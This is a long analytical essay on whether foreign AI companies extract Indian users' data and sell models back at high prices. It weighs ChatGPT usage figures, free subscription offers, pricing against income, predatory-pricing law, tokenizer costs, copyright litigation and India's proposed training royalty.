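If Indians each send 25 per cent fewer messages than Americans, India's lead in users no longer gives it a lead in data. India could still supply more training data if the company deliberately selected more Indian chats, and there is some reason to think that companies would. Anthropic, for example, has been curating better training data in ten Indian languages, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*. But a company can also buy or commission text in those languages, so this doesn't show that Anthropic selects more chats from Indian users.

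The comparison has probably shifted in Kant's favour since he spoke. Singh said in November 2026 that India's user base had doubled since January. He gave neither number, but if the January figure was close to Altman's 100 million, India now has nearly 200 million weekly users. Epoch AI's figures suggest that ChatGPT had about 750 million weekly users in mid-2025, each sending an average of just over three messages a day. At that rate, 200 million Indians would send more than 600 million messages a day, nearly twice the American total of July 2025. But the American total must have grown too, and new users send fewer messages, so India's actual lead is probably much smaller.

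However, Zinnov put India's share of global ChatGPT traffic at about 10 per cent in May 2026, below the American share of messages ten months earlier. If "traffic" means messages, India was still behind the United States in May. The figure more likely refers to website visits, because it is so close to Similarweb's, and website visits exclude use of the phone app, which is how most Indians use ChatGPT.

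### What more chats add

Once a company has millions of similar chats, another million improves the model very little. So even if it were confirmed that India provides 33 per cent more data than the United States, that data would not necessarily improve ChatGPT by 33 per cent more.

People send ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, or ten million about every six minutes. If OpenAI wanted ten million chats for a round of post-training, it would run short of good examples and reliable ratings long before it ran short of chats. More ratings help, but each adds less than the one before. If a company uses them to estimate whether people prefer longer answers, the random error in its estimate falls with the square root of the number of ratings. A third more ratings would reduce the error by 13 per cent, and halving it would take four times the original number.

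Volume matters most for rare questions. A type of question that makes up one message in a million, such as how to fix a particular fault in a particular spreadsheet formula, turns up 2,500 times a day. Without India's estimated 340 million daily messages, it would still turn up about 2,160 times, and the model would be no worse at answering it. But nearly everyone who would ask a question in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, lives in that region, so without Indian users the company would hardly ever see one.

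The five analysts who spoke to Reuters had this second case in mind. They argued that Indian users' mixture of languages and dialects is largely missing from existing training data and would be a severe test for the models. Sagar Vishnoi of the think tank Future Shift Labs said that free plans in India fill gaps in companies' knowledge of how people in the region behave. This is plausible, particularly because there is little else to learn from, as with Hindi web pages. Unlike translated textbooks, a chat in which somebody switches between Tamil and English mid-sentence shows how people really write.

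It is less clear how much of this material India supplies. According to OpenAI, more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and the most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Hindi is not in the top three, even though India has more users than almost any other country, so many Indians must be writing mostly in English. OpenAI counts each user under the language they use in the most messages, so the ranking leaves out people who write in Hindi only occasionally. Still, much of the Indian data is probably closer to what the model already has than the analysts suggest. It would add more knowledge of Indian exams, laws and job applications than of Indian languages.

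India has the second-largest user base of both ChatGPT and Claude but brings in only a fraction of their revenue. *India is the AI world's most valuable unpaid intern*, a Bloomberg column in ThePrint that agrees with Kant, infers from this that the country currently matters more for training than for income. This inference is weak because a company that wanted Indians as future customers would also accept low revenue today, even if their chats were worthless for training.

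## Whether the models are sold back at a high price

In the third step of his argument, Kant predicts that the companies will sell products to the Global South "at a very high cost". He gave no date or amount, so nobody can prove him wrong yet. By December 2026 the prediction had not come true for ordinary Indian users, who could use ChatGPT for free or pay less than $5 a month for a better version. But the standard $20 plans are already very expensive for most people in India and Kenya. High prices are also a more realistic worry for Indian businesses that build products on the models.

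A price can be high in itself, high compared with what people earn, or high compared with what the company spends to supply the service. A $20 subscription takes a far larger share of a Kenyan's income than of a New Yorker's. A company that offers a free service still pays for chips and electricity. Kant's charge of predatory pricing depends on how the price compares with the company's costs.

### The free offers and what followed

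Perplexity, the AI search company, made the first big offer in July 2025, a free year of its Pro plan for customers of Bharti Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator. The next month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India at ₹399, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) converts to less than $5. Go was OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, and India was the first country to get it. When OpenAI brought Go to the United States in January 2026, it charged $8 a month.

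The offers then became more generous. In October 2025, Google partnered with Reliance Jio, India's largest telecom operator (Bordoloi, 2025, *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*). The partnership gave Jio customers 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes the stronger versions of Gemini. From 4 November, OpenAI gave Indians who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go.

| Plan | Offer began | Free period | Normal price per month | First free periods end |
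|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro, through Airtel | July 2025 | 12 months | about ₹1,420 | July 2026 |
| Google AI Pro, through Jio | October 2025 | 18 months | ₹1,950 | about April 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go | November 2025 | 12 months | ₹399 | November 2026 |

The monthly prices for Perplexity and Google are the total values Business Standard gives for the two offers, ₹17,000 and ₹35,100, divided by the number of months in each.

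A plan to raise prices in India later is only one possible reason for these free offers. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, said in an article carried by Scroll that the Airtel deal would keep Perplexity competitive and help it raise money. He pointed out that its valuation had risen after the Indian launch. Perplexity had also made similar offers to owners of Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States and to students worldwide. If investors value a company for its number of users, it can gain from a giveaway even if it never makes money from those users.

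By early 2026 the companies wanted more of those users to pay. Perplexity stopped accepting new free subscribers on 16 January. PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026), a copy of a February TechCrunch report, describes companies ending free promotions to try to win paid subscribers.

In late August 2026, OpenAI also began showing ads in India to adults on the Free and Go plans, according to *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026). The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says it keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers see totals such as the number of clicks, but no chats or personal details. Users who pay ₹399 for Go still see ads, but more expensive plans such as Plus have none.

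Advertising makes Kant's forecast less likely in the form he gave it. In Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026), Raji, the head of technology for OpenAI's applications, said that ads can help pay for the free tier. If they bring in enough, OpenAI could offer the free tier indefinitely, as Google has done with its search engine. India would still be paying, because Indian firms would buy many of the ads and recover the money from their customers, but poor users would barely notice.

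The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) reported. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) confirmed on 1 December that the plan renews at ₹399 a month, the same price as at its launch, unless the user cancels.

Some users could pay even less. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an offer of ₹99 a month for three months that reportedly appears to some people who try to cancel. Users were advised to give price as their reason for leaving and Gemini as their alternative. OpenAI has not said whether the discount is an attempt to keep subscribers or a test. Either way, OpenAI would not need to offer Indians a 75% discount if it could charge them whatever it liked.

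It is not known how many people stayed on as paying subscribers. Prabhjeet Singh, the head of OpenAI's Indian business, told an interviewer in November that the challenge was to turn active users into paying ones, but he gave no subscriber numbers, according to EconoTimes. Many free years had also not run out by early December, because people signed up at different times.

Perplexity's offer ended earlier, so there is more evidence about it. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports estimates from the market research firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures. People in India downloaded the app 56 million times in the seven months when the offer was open to newcomers and 3.3 million times in the next six months, a fall of more than 90 per cent. The app still had about 14 million monthly users in July 2026, which was 37 per cent below its October 2025 peak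 but more than five times the average before the offer.

Revenue rose too but remained tiny. Appfigures estimates that Perplexity earned $156,000 from Indian phone users in July 2026 after app store fees, up from $70,000 in December. That is about one cent per monthly user. If each subscriber paid $20 a month and the stores kept 15 to 30 per cent, about 10,000 people paid, or fewer than one user in a thousand. The real number is probably higher, because some people pay on the website. But the free plans renewed automatically, and Sensor Tower can't tell people who chose to pay from people who forgot to cancel.

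So when Perplexity began charging for what it had given away, very few people paid. Most either went back to the ordinary free version or left. Perplexity is only one company, and it has strong free competitors. ChatGPT has a much cheaper plan and more loyal users, so more of its users will probably pay. But Perplexity's result doesn't suggest that a free year makes Indians willing to pay a high price.

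### India's share of downloads and revenue

India accounts for a large share of the world's AI app downloads but very little of the revenue. It made roughly one in five downloads in 2025, according to Sensor Tower data cited in The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) cites a January 2026 Sensor Tower report with a lower figure, 16 per cent of 3.8 billion downloads, possibly because the two figures cover different months or apps. The January report puts India's share of in-app purchase revenue from AI apps at less than 1 per cent.

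Indian users brought in less revenue than average even before the free year of Go. In the second quarter of 2025, before Go existed, ChatGPT's app took in $9 million in India and $773 million worldwide, according to the Sensor Tower estimates in BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*. India therefore accounted for 1.2 per cent of the app's revenue but had about 13.5 per cent of its monthly users at around that time, so an Indian user brought in about a twelfth of what the average user did.

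Indians spend little on apps. PocketGamer.biz's *India's mobile in-app purchase revenue tops $300m in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was among India's top three apps by revenue in the first quarter of 2026, but that all apps in the country, including games, took in only a little over $300 million. ChatGPT earned about two and a half times that amount worldwide in a single quarter of 2025.

All these figures leave out subscriptions bought on a website and payments by businesses, but they still show a practical limit on what companies can charge consumers. Even a company with no competitors would want the price that earns it the most, and that price is low in a country where people have little to spend. If OpenAI raised the price of Go from ₹399 to the ₹1,950 that Google charges for AI Pro, it would lose revenue unless more than a fifth of Go subscribers stayed.

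### The price compared with income

A price that is low for an American can be high for an Indian. The table below compares a $20 subscription with a rough measure of average monthly income, which is the World Bank's 2024 figure for output per person divided by twelve.

| | India | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income per person | $225 | $184 | $7,150 |
| $20 plan as a share of income | 8.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |

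The plan would have to cost about $640 a month to take up 8.9 per cent of the average American income. By this measure, the high price that Kant predicted already exists.

The comparison somewhat overstates the burden on earners, because the averages include children and others who earn nothing. Kenya's average wage is higher, at about $540 a month according to Wilson and colleagues, and $20 is 3.7 per cent of that. But most of the data workers they surveyed earned $200–300 a month. A Kenyan who labels data for $250 a month would spend 8 per cent of their pay on a subscription to the kind of model they help to improve.

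ChatGPT Go is much easier to afford. It costs about $4.50 in India, which is 2 per cent of the average Indian income. In the US it costs $8, or only 0.1 per cent of the average American income, so Indians pay less for the plan but spend about eighteen times as large a share of their income on it. Business Standard puts Jio's average revenue per user, which covers calls and mobile data, at ₹211 a month in September 2025. Go costs nearly twice as much as that, and Google AI Pro more than nine times as much.

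According to Outlook Business, Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy who called for lower prices in poorer countries, said at the summit that Kenya was among the largest users of ChatGPT subscriptions, but that at around $20 a month they were still expensive for many people.

The differentiated pricing that Thigo wants can benefit the seller as well as the buyer. A company gains from an extra subscriber at any price above the cost of serving that person, as long as cheap subscriptions don't replace full-price ones. It therefore has to stop Americans from buying the Kenyan subscription, for example by checking which country issued the payment card. Drug companies have long sold some medicines more cheaply in poor countries on the same principle.

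OpenAI already charges less in India than in the United States for Go, which is cheaper and weaker than its standard $20 plan. But for the $20 plan to take the same share of income in both countries, it would have to cost about 63 cents in India, or roughly ₹55. No company is likely to sell its standard plan at that price, because every answer costs money to produce.

### The charge of predatory pricing

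In October 2025, Kant called the free offers predatory, a term with a legal meaning. India's Competition Act of 2002 forbids a dominant firm from selling below cost "with a view to reduce competition or eliminate the competitors". The Competition Commission of India normally compares the price with average variable cost, which includes only costs that rise as more units are sold. For a chatbot, these are mainly computing and electricity, and they exclude the original cost of training the model.

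Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* ruling in 1993, American courts have also required a company that sues to show that the accused firm is likely to recover its losses later by charging more, which is called recoupment. European courts don't require proof of recoupment, and the Indian act doesn't mention it. It matters to Kant's argument whatever the law requires, because he predicts it will happen. Without it, Indian users get a cheap service at the expense of American investors.

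Whether the price is below cost can be estimated from what OpenAI charges developers. In August 2025 it charged them $1.25 per million tokens that its GPT-5 model read and $10 per million that it wrote. Suppose a user sends three messages a day, close to the worldwide average, and that for each one the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500:

1,500 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 + 500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.007 per message

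At the prices developers pay, ninety messages a month would cost about 62 cents. The true cost is probably lower, since those prices include some profit and free users mostly get cheaper models. A free plan without ads loses money on any estimate. The Go plan's $4.50 a month is well above the cost of serving an average user, but OpenAI would lose money on someone who sends fifty messages a day, which would cost about $10 a month.

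At 62 cents each, serving the more than 100 million weekly users in India that OpenAI (2026) reported would cost roughly $60 million a month. The app earned about $3 million a month there in mid-2025. These figures are from different dates and the cost estimate is probably too high, but the gap is large enough that OpenAI almost certainly spent more on serving Indians than it earned from them, which supports Kant on this point.

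It is harder to show that OpenAI is dominant in the legal sense, meaning that it can act without much regard for its competitors. ChatGPT has a strong position in India, where its app had more than four times as many daily users as Gemini's in late 2025. But Google owns Android, the system on most Indian phones, and OpenAI discounts its plan for people who say they are moving to Gemini, which shows that it is paying attention to a competitor.

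The commission has ruled on free services before. In 2011 it fined the National Stock Exchange for charging nothing for trading in currency derivatives while it earned profits elsewhere. In 2017 it dismissed a complaint by Airtel about Jio, which had entered the mobile market the year before with months of free calls and data. The commission reasoned that Jio's free service was not an abuse of dominance because Jio was a new entrant with less than 7 per cent of subscribers. Perplexity's position in 2025 was closer to Jio's, while OpenAI and Google would have more reason to worry about the stock exchange ruling.

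Events after the Jio ruling partly support Kant. Several operators closed or merged, Jio became the largest, and the three remaining private companies raised their prices in 2019, 2021 and 2024. So India has already seen a free offer followed by fewer competitors and higher prices. But mobile data did not become very expensive. In December 2025, analysts at Bank of America said Indians were still using 20–30 gigabytes of it for $2 a month, according to Business Standard.

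Losses on chatbots should also be harder to recoup than losses on phone service. A new mobile operator needs radio frequencies and thousands of towers, while a new chatbot company can rent computers and run an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train. If OpenAI charged Indians several times its costs for help with homework or letters, Google or a local company could undercut it within weeks, and most users would lose little by switching.

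This protection is weaker for difficult work. Open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones, and a company that needs the best model for programming or research may accept a high price. Habit, saved chats and deals with phone operators also help the incumbent keep its users. Competition also can't prevent a price rise caused by costs. If every company is losing money on free users and investors lose patience, they may all cut their free plans at about the same time, even if none has a monopoly. I think this is more likely to raise prices than what Kant describes, although prices would probably end up near cost.

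Free offers can harm Indian companies even if the companies making them never recoup their losses. A start-up in Bengaluru can't easily sell a Hindi chatbot for ₹200 a month when three foreign ones are free, so it may close or never launch. A competition authority might see little wrong, because consumers would still have plenty of choice. But losing Indian start-ups this way would be a serious setback for Kant, who wants India to have its own models.

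### What developers pay

Businesses that build on a model through its API pay by the token, and output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. OpenAI says India is among its top five countries for API users. These customers matter more to Kant's forecast than people who chat on their phones, because an Indian bank's or hospital's apps may come to depend on a foreign model, and businesses can pay more than students.

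The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen sharply. In November 2022, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. By October 2024, the cheapest such model cost 7 cents. Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that prices for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The fastest falls were recent, so they may not last.

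Prices for the most advanced models have moved less steadily. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written for GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-5, a far better model, cost $1.25 and $10 in August 2025. But four months later OpenAI priced GPT-5.2 at $1.75 and $14, 40 per cent more, and the Pro version at $21 and $168. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers pay for those tokens too, so a task can cost more even when the price per token falls.

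This makes a simple version of the forecast unlikely. An Indian company that is happy with what last year's models can do can expect to pay much less for the same ability next year, but the bill may keep growing for a company that always needs the best model.

#### Why Hindi and Tamil cost more

The same sentence usually takes more tokens in an Indian language than in English, so it costs more at the same price per token. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, learns common character sequences from sample text and treats each as one token. A common English word is usually a single token. The tokenizer breaks Hindi words into small pieces because each Hindi letter takes three bytes to store, compared with one for an English letter, and because the shortage of Hindi web pages means it learns few Hindi sequences.

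In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another (*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*). The same year, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's API in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got worse results (*Do All Languages Cost the Same?*).

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it for GPT-5. In the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI listed how many tokens the old and new tokenizers needed for the same short greeting.

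| Language | Tokens, GPT-4 (2023) | Compared with English | Tokens, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Tamil | 116 | 4.3 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

The table's ratios come from one greeting chosen by the company, and other text will give different ratios. At the table's current ratios, a million replies of 200 English tokens each would cost $2,000 to generate at GPT-5's price, and the same replies would cost about $2,600 in Hindi and $2,900 in Tamil. At the old ratios, they would have cost about $6,700 in Hindi and $8,600 in Tamil.

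The extra charge applies only to customers who pay by the token. Someone who uses ChatGPT Go in Tamil pays the same ₹399 as everyone else. The charge may also be smaller for models that reason at length, because they often reason in English even when the question and answer are in Tamil.

#### Why start-ups still find the models expensive

Although prices have fallen, Indian founders in Outlook Business' *Dear Sam Altman, Indian Start-Ups Have A Wishlist For You* call OpenAI's pricing prohibitive and say it leaves them too little gain over hiring people.

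The complaint makes sense even if the price per token is the same everywhere. Suppose a model can do an hour of customer support for $1. A company that pays its staff $20 an hour saves $19, but a company that pays $2 saves only $1. If the second company's customers speak Tamil and the model needs 50% more tokens, the saving falls to 50 cents, which may not cover the cost of setting up the system and correcting its mistakes.

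The founders want OpenAI to give start-ups free credits, as Amazon and Google did to attract customers to their cloud computing services. Credits would help a young company at first, but once it has built its product around one model, it has to pay the full price or rebuild when the credits run out. Start-ups may therefore be asking for the kind of offer that Kant warns against.

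## Whether using the data without payment is unfair

The fourth step in Kant's argument is that the arrangement is unfair, dangerous or both. It could be unfair to the people whose data the companies use, such as a journalist whose articles end up in a training set. It could also be unfair to a country whose people supply the data while the profit goes elsewhere. These are different complaints, because if a company in Bengaluru trained a model on the same articles without asking, the profit would stay in India but the journalist would still be unpaid.

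The charge of unfairness is strongest for authors whose work was copied without their agreement and weakest for people who chat with a free model. Even where it holds, it mainly supports paying people, which building a national model doesn't do by itself.

### The data colonialism thesis

The comparison between taking data and colonial rule is older than ChatGPT. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave it its best-known form. Their *Data Colonialism* describes a combination of the "predatory extractive practices" of historical colonialism with computing's methods of quantification. They reject the popular idea that data is the new oil, because oil exists whether or not anyone drills for it, while data exists only once somebody has arranged for daily life to produce it. For example, a chat between neighbours leaves a record when it takes place on a messaging app instead of in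 person. They call such arrangements "data relations" and argue that these make the conversion of daily life into data seem natural.

Other critics of technology companies, such as those who write about "surveillance capitalism", also say the companies continuously extract economic value from people's lives. Couldry and Mejias (2022) say their thesis differs by placing this extraction within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. In their view, historical colonialism prepared the ground for industrial capitalism, and data colonialism may be preparing it for a later form of capitalism that nobody can yet describe.

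Couldry and Mejias's data colonialism thesis supports Kant less than its name suggests. They argue that the appropriation happens wherever people are connected to digital infrastructure, so it affects Americans as well as Indians. They also object to the taking itself, not just to how much people are paid. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quotes them describing a social order for "the appropriation of human life". An Indian company that collected Indians' chats to train an Indian model would be part of the same order.

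Karen Hao's version is about AI and much closer to Kant's wording. She warns against companies "taking the data and trying to sell it back" to communities. She takes the phrase from Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who run Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. They say colonisers took their land and tried to sell it back to them, and companies are now doing the same with their data. Hao sympathises with poor countries that offer their data in return for a place in the AI industry, since without capital they have little else to offer. But she thinks they end up giving richer countries more power over them.

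However, Hao thinks no country except the United States and China should try to copy Silicon Valley's approach. She prefers small, specialised systems that communities control to large models. Te Hiku, for example, built a speech recognition tool for the Māori language in constant consultation with its speakers and refused to give their data to large technology companies. Kant's view in July 2026 that India doesn't need the world's biggest models is closer to Hao's than the headlines from the summit were.

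Other critics use the same vocabulary for different complaints. In The Wire, the Indian legal scholars Vijay K. Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui use "AI colonialism" to refer mostly to data centres that use up scarce water and workers who remove violent material from datasets. They say little about payment for data.

### The comparison with colonial trade

In the nineteenth century, India exported raw cotton to Britain and bought cloth from the mills of Lancashire. Kant's charge of "neo colonization" relies on a parallel with this kind of trade. Unprocessed data leaves India, American companies do most of the skilled work and take most of the profit, and India buys the finished product. This part of the comparison is accurate. The American companies gain engineers and experience as well as money, which makes it harder for India to catch up.

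The comparison with colonial trade is much weaker when it comes to force. Britain governed India and wrote its trade rules. In 1896 the colonial government taxed cloth from Indian mills to offset the duty on British imports. India now makes its own rules, and in 2020 it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It could make American companies pay for data. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions*, complains that the government talks of data sovereignty and royalties but used the summit to seek investment from the same companies.

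A defender of the comparison can point out that outside pressure limits India's freedom in practice. In 2025, while negotiating over American tariffs, India dropped a 6 per cent tax on foreign companies' online advertising revenue. But a government that gives up a tax in a negotiation is still in a very different position from a colony.

The comparison with cotton also overstates how much American companies need the data. Lancashire could not grow cotton, but American companies could build a strong English-language model with hardly any text from the Global South. They also take most of their free material from rich countries, whose bloggers and forum users are usually unpaid too. The Global South differs in how little of the gain it gets back. An unpaid writer in Ohio, unlike one in Chennai, lives in the country that gets the jobs, the taxes and most of the rise in share prices. This seems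 to be the best version of the complaint on behalf of countries, but it would be almost as strong if the data had come from somewhere else.

Finally, British cloth put many Indian weavers out of work, whereas India had no chatbot industry for US models to displace. A closer parallel may be India's large software services industry, which Tiwari and Siddiqui say faces an existential threat from AI coding tools.

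### Objections to the charge

#### Copying does not use up the data

When OpenAI copies a newspaper article, the article stays on the newspaper's website, and an Indian developer can train on it too. Cotton is different, because nobody in Mumbai can spin a bale that has gone to Manchester. The word "extraction" is therefore misleading if it suggests that India has less data afterwards.

The newspaper can still lose income, because a model may reduce its readership and licence sales. Economists disagree about how much this matters. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper on copyright from a committee set up by India's commerce ministry, gives both sides. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel argues that payment would be a windfall for copyright owners, who produced their work for other reasons, and that the public would gain nothing. Jorge Padilla and Kadambari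 Prasad, in a study commissioned by the record industry, reply that AI music competes with the musicians whose work was used to train the models. They add that future models will need new work, which unpaid musicians may not produce.

Martens is probably right about a forum post from 2012, whose author never expected any money. The argument against Martens is stronger for people who sell what they write or record. DPIIT supports that argument with a finding that writing jobs fell by 30 per cent after ChatGPT launched, but the underlying study measured job posts on an online freelancing platform. It shows that demand for some kinds of writing fell sharply, but it doesn't show that writers in general lost 30 per cent of their work.

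Chats are different from articles because only the company that runs the service has them. An Indian start-up can't train on what Indians type into ChatGPT, even though a copy would cost almost nothing to make. OpenAI therefore gets both the bargaining power and the profit from this data. If copying data does no harm, OpenAI has as much reason to share it as to take it. Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing, since people reveal a great deal to chatbots and can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed.

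#### Users get a free service in return

Most Indian users pay nothing for ChatGPT, though it costs OpenAI money to serve them. This answers the complaint fairly well for users, but not for writers of web text, who did not agree to any exchange. A newspaper in Madurai, for example, does not benefit when students in Delhi get free help with their homework.

A broader version of the objection is that Indian society as a whole gets something in return for the data. The Delhi High Court reasoned somewhat like this in July 2026, when it refused to restrain OpenAI in a copyright case. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge considered the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them without paying. This is a good reason not to shut the service down. But when a government takes land for a road that benefits everyone, it normally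 still pays the landowner.

#### One person's data is worth very little

The working paper cites Sy Damle, a former American copyright official, who told Congress that the supply of training data is so large that no single owner could demand more than nominal compensation. Leaving almost any one person's writing out of the training data would make ChatGPT no worse, but OpenAI could not have built ChatGPT without the writing of all those people together.

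The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this problem. Suppose two Tamil newspapers carry nearly the same stories, and a developer would earn an extra $10 million from training on either archive or on both. If it already has one archive, the other adds nothing. Each newspaper could therefore be told that its archive is worthless, although the two together are worth $10 million. The Shapley value takes the average of what each archive adds over every order in which the developer could acquire them:

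½ × $10 million + ½ × $0 = $5 million for each newspaper

This seems fair, but it is impractical for a real model. With 20 sources there are more than a million combinations, and in principle the developer would have to train a separate model on each. DPIIT also doubts that the method can capture the complex interactions inside a neural network. So nobody can measure what each person contributed, even though the data as a whole is clearly valuable.

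Even a large total can come to very little per person. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue set aside 2 per cent for 500 million users, each would get 40 cents a year. Users would probably benefit more if the money were spent collectively, for example on public datasets in their languages.

### The student and the newspaper

A student in Hyderabad who uses ChatGPT's free plan has a weak complaint about not being paid. The student accepted the terms, gets a useful service and can turn off training without losing it, as the doctoral student Anees Hassan did. The student therefore doesn't have to provide training data in exchange for the service. The student could fairly object that training is on by default and that few people read the terms, but that is more a reason for a clearer question at sign-up than for payment.

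A Tamil newspaper would have a better complaint if OpenAI had scraped its archive. The closest real case is the news agency ANI's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI for training on its articles without permission. ANI asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, an order to stop while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused the request on 24 July 2026.

SCC Online's *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training* explains the reasoning. Indian law allows "fair dealing" with a copyright work for "private or personal use, including research". The judge held that this can cover a company that stores articles only to train a model. To decide whether the dealing was fair, he asked whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, whether this harmed ANI's business, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. ANI lost on all three. It had no evidence of lost subscribers or market share,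 and it had not used the available means to block OpenAI's crawler. It had also offered OpenAI its content for $7.5 million, so money could compensate it if it eventually won. All these findings are provisional.

A Tamil newspaper would probably have the same trouble proving a loss. But its moral claim is somewhat stronger than ANI's, because good Tamil text is scarce, so each archive adds more to what a model can do in the language. A small newspaper may also not have known that it could block crawlers, and blocking them now would not remove what they have already copied.

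Its best argument is that other publishers get paid. DPIIT lists licensing deals that OpenAI has made with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde, among others, and ANI told the committee that Indian creators must not be left out of this market. If a company pays for an American archive and takes a Tamil one for free, the most likely reason is that the American publisher is better able to sue. Kant seems to have this kind of unfairness between countries in mind. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of these deals also let OpenAI show recent articles in its answers, which is worth paying for separately.

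### Karya and the paid speaker

Villagers who are paid to record sentences have the weakest claim that their data was taken without payment, though it still matters whether the wage is fair. Karya, the non-profit represented on Kant's panel, pays for this kind of work. According to TIME, its co-founder Manu Chopra got the idea in 2017 when he visited a data company in Mumbai whose workers earned $0.40 an hour for data worth at least ten times that.

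Karya sells datasets to technology companies at the market rate. For the simplest task, a worker at home reads sentences aloud into a phone in their mother tongue. NDTV reported in February 2026 that this pays $5, or about ₹455, an hour. That is around 20 times the Indian minimum wage. The Mulago Foundation, which funds Karya, reports that Karya keeps about 30 per cent of each contract's value, with a target of 20 per cent, and passes the rest to workers. If Karya keeps 30 per cent, a $100,000 contract would pay for 14,000 hours of work at $5 an hour.

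Karya's workers also have a claim on later sales. Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* gives Karya's example of a Marathi dataset made for Microsoft. If Karya later sold it to Google, the people who recorded it would be paid again. This addresses the complaint that contributors get nothing when their data turns out to be valuable, but it depends on finding a second buyer, and workers get no extra payment if Microsoft's product does well.

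The amounts are still small. By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers. That averages about $22 per worker, or between four and five hours' pay at the minimum rate. Active workers probably earned more, since some of those who signed up may have done no work, but Karya itself describes the income as supplementary. It is also unclear how unusual the pay is. NITI Aayog's *Leveraging AI for Linguistic Inclusivity* says that Karya pays 50 per cent more than the industry standard. If that standard is anywhere near the $0.40 Chopra saw, however, $5 an hour is far more than 50 per cent higher.

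Paying for data on a much larger scale would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it. The 20 billion tokens of Hindi that a model might learn from the web amount to 10 billion words, at two tokens to a word. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour at Karya's rate, replacing that text would take 10 million hours and cost $50 million, before Karya's share. This is more than eleven times what Karya has paid out in its history. The new text would be less varied than the web, and companies have little reason to buy it while the web is free.

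### India's proposed royalty

If the wrong is that people aren't paid, the remedy is to pay them. An Indian model's developers would do so only if they chose to or the law required it. The committee behind the working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed such a law in December 2025. DPIIT succeeded the industrial policy department that Kant once ran.

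1. A developer may train on any copyright work to which it has lawful access. The owner can't refuse, but the developer can't get around a paywall without paying for access.
2. The developer pays nothing during training. Once it earns money from the model, it pays a fixed percentage of its gross global revenue from that model every year. This also applies to models already on the market.
3. A committee appointed by the government sets the percentage and reviews it every three years. Anyone affected can challenge it in court.
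4. The money goes to a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). The developer also files a short form showing what kinds of work it used, such as text, music or film.
5. CRCAT divides the money between those kinds of work and passes it to one member society for each. The societies pay owners who have registered their works, whether or not they are members.

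The paper doesn't set a percentage, but it cites an earlier ruling that made Indian radio stations pay music owners 2 per cent of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $200 million a year. If 90 per cent of that were split equally among a million registered owners of text, each would get $180. A Tamil poet would welcome that amount, but it would be nearly useless to a newspaper, so the formula each society chooses for dividing the money would matter a great deal.

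Of the three people in the examples, only the newspaper's owner would clearly benefit. The student would get nothing for chatting, and the village speaker would still depend mainly on wages. So the royalty would not pay for user data, which is most likely what Kant meant.

Charging a share of global revenue also creates a problem. India supplies perhaps 2 per cent of the web text used in pre-training. If Indian owners received 2 per cent of a company's revenue for that, and owners elsewhere charged in proportion, royalties would take all of it:

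2% ÷ 0.02 = 100%

If a company could afford to pay 5 per cent of its revenue to all the world's authors, India's share would be 0.1 per cent, or $10 million in the example. Foreign owners might also register in India, since the Berne Convention generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. The rate could then be higher, but much of the money would leave India.

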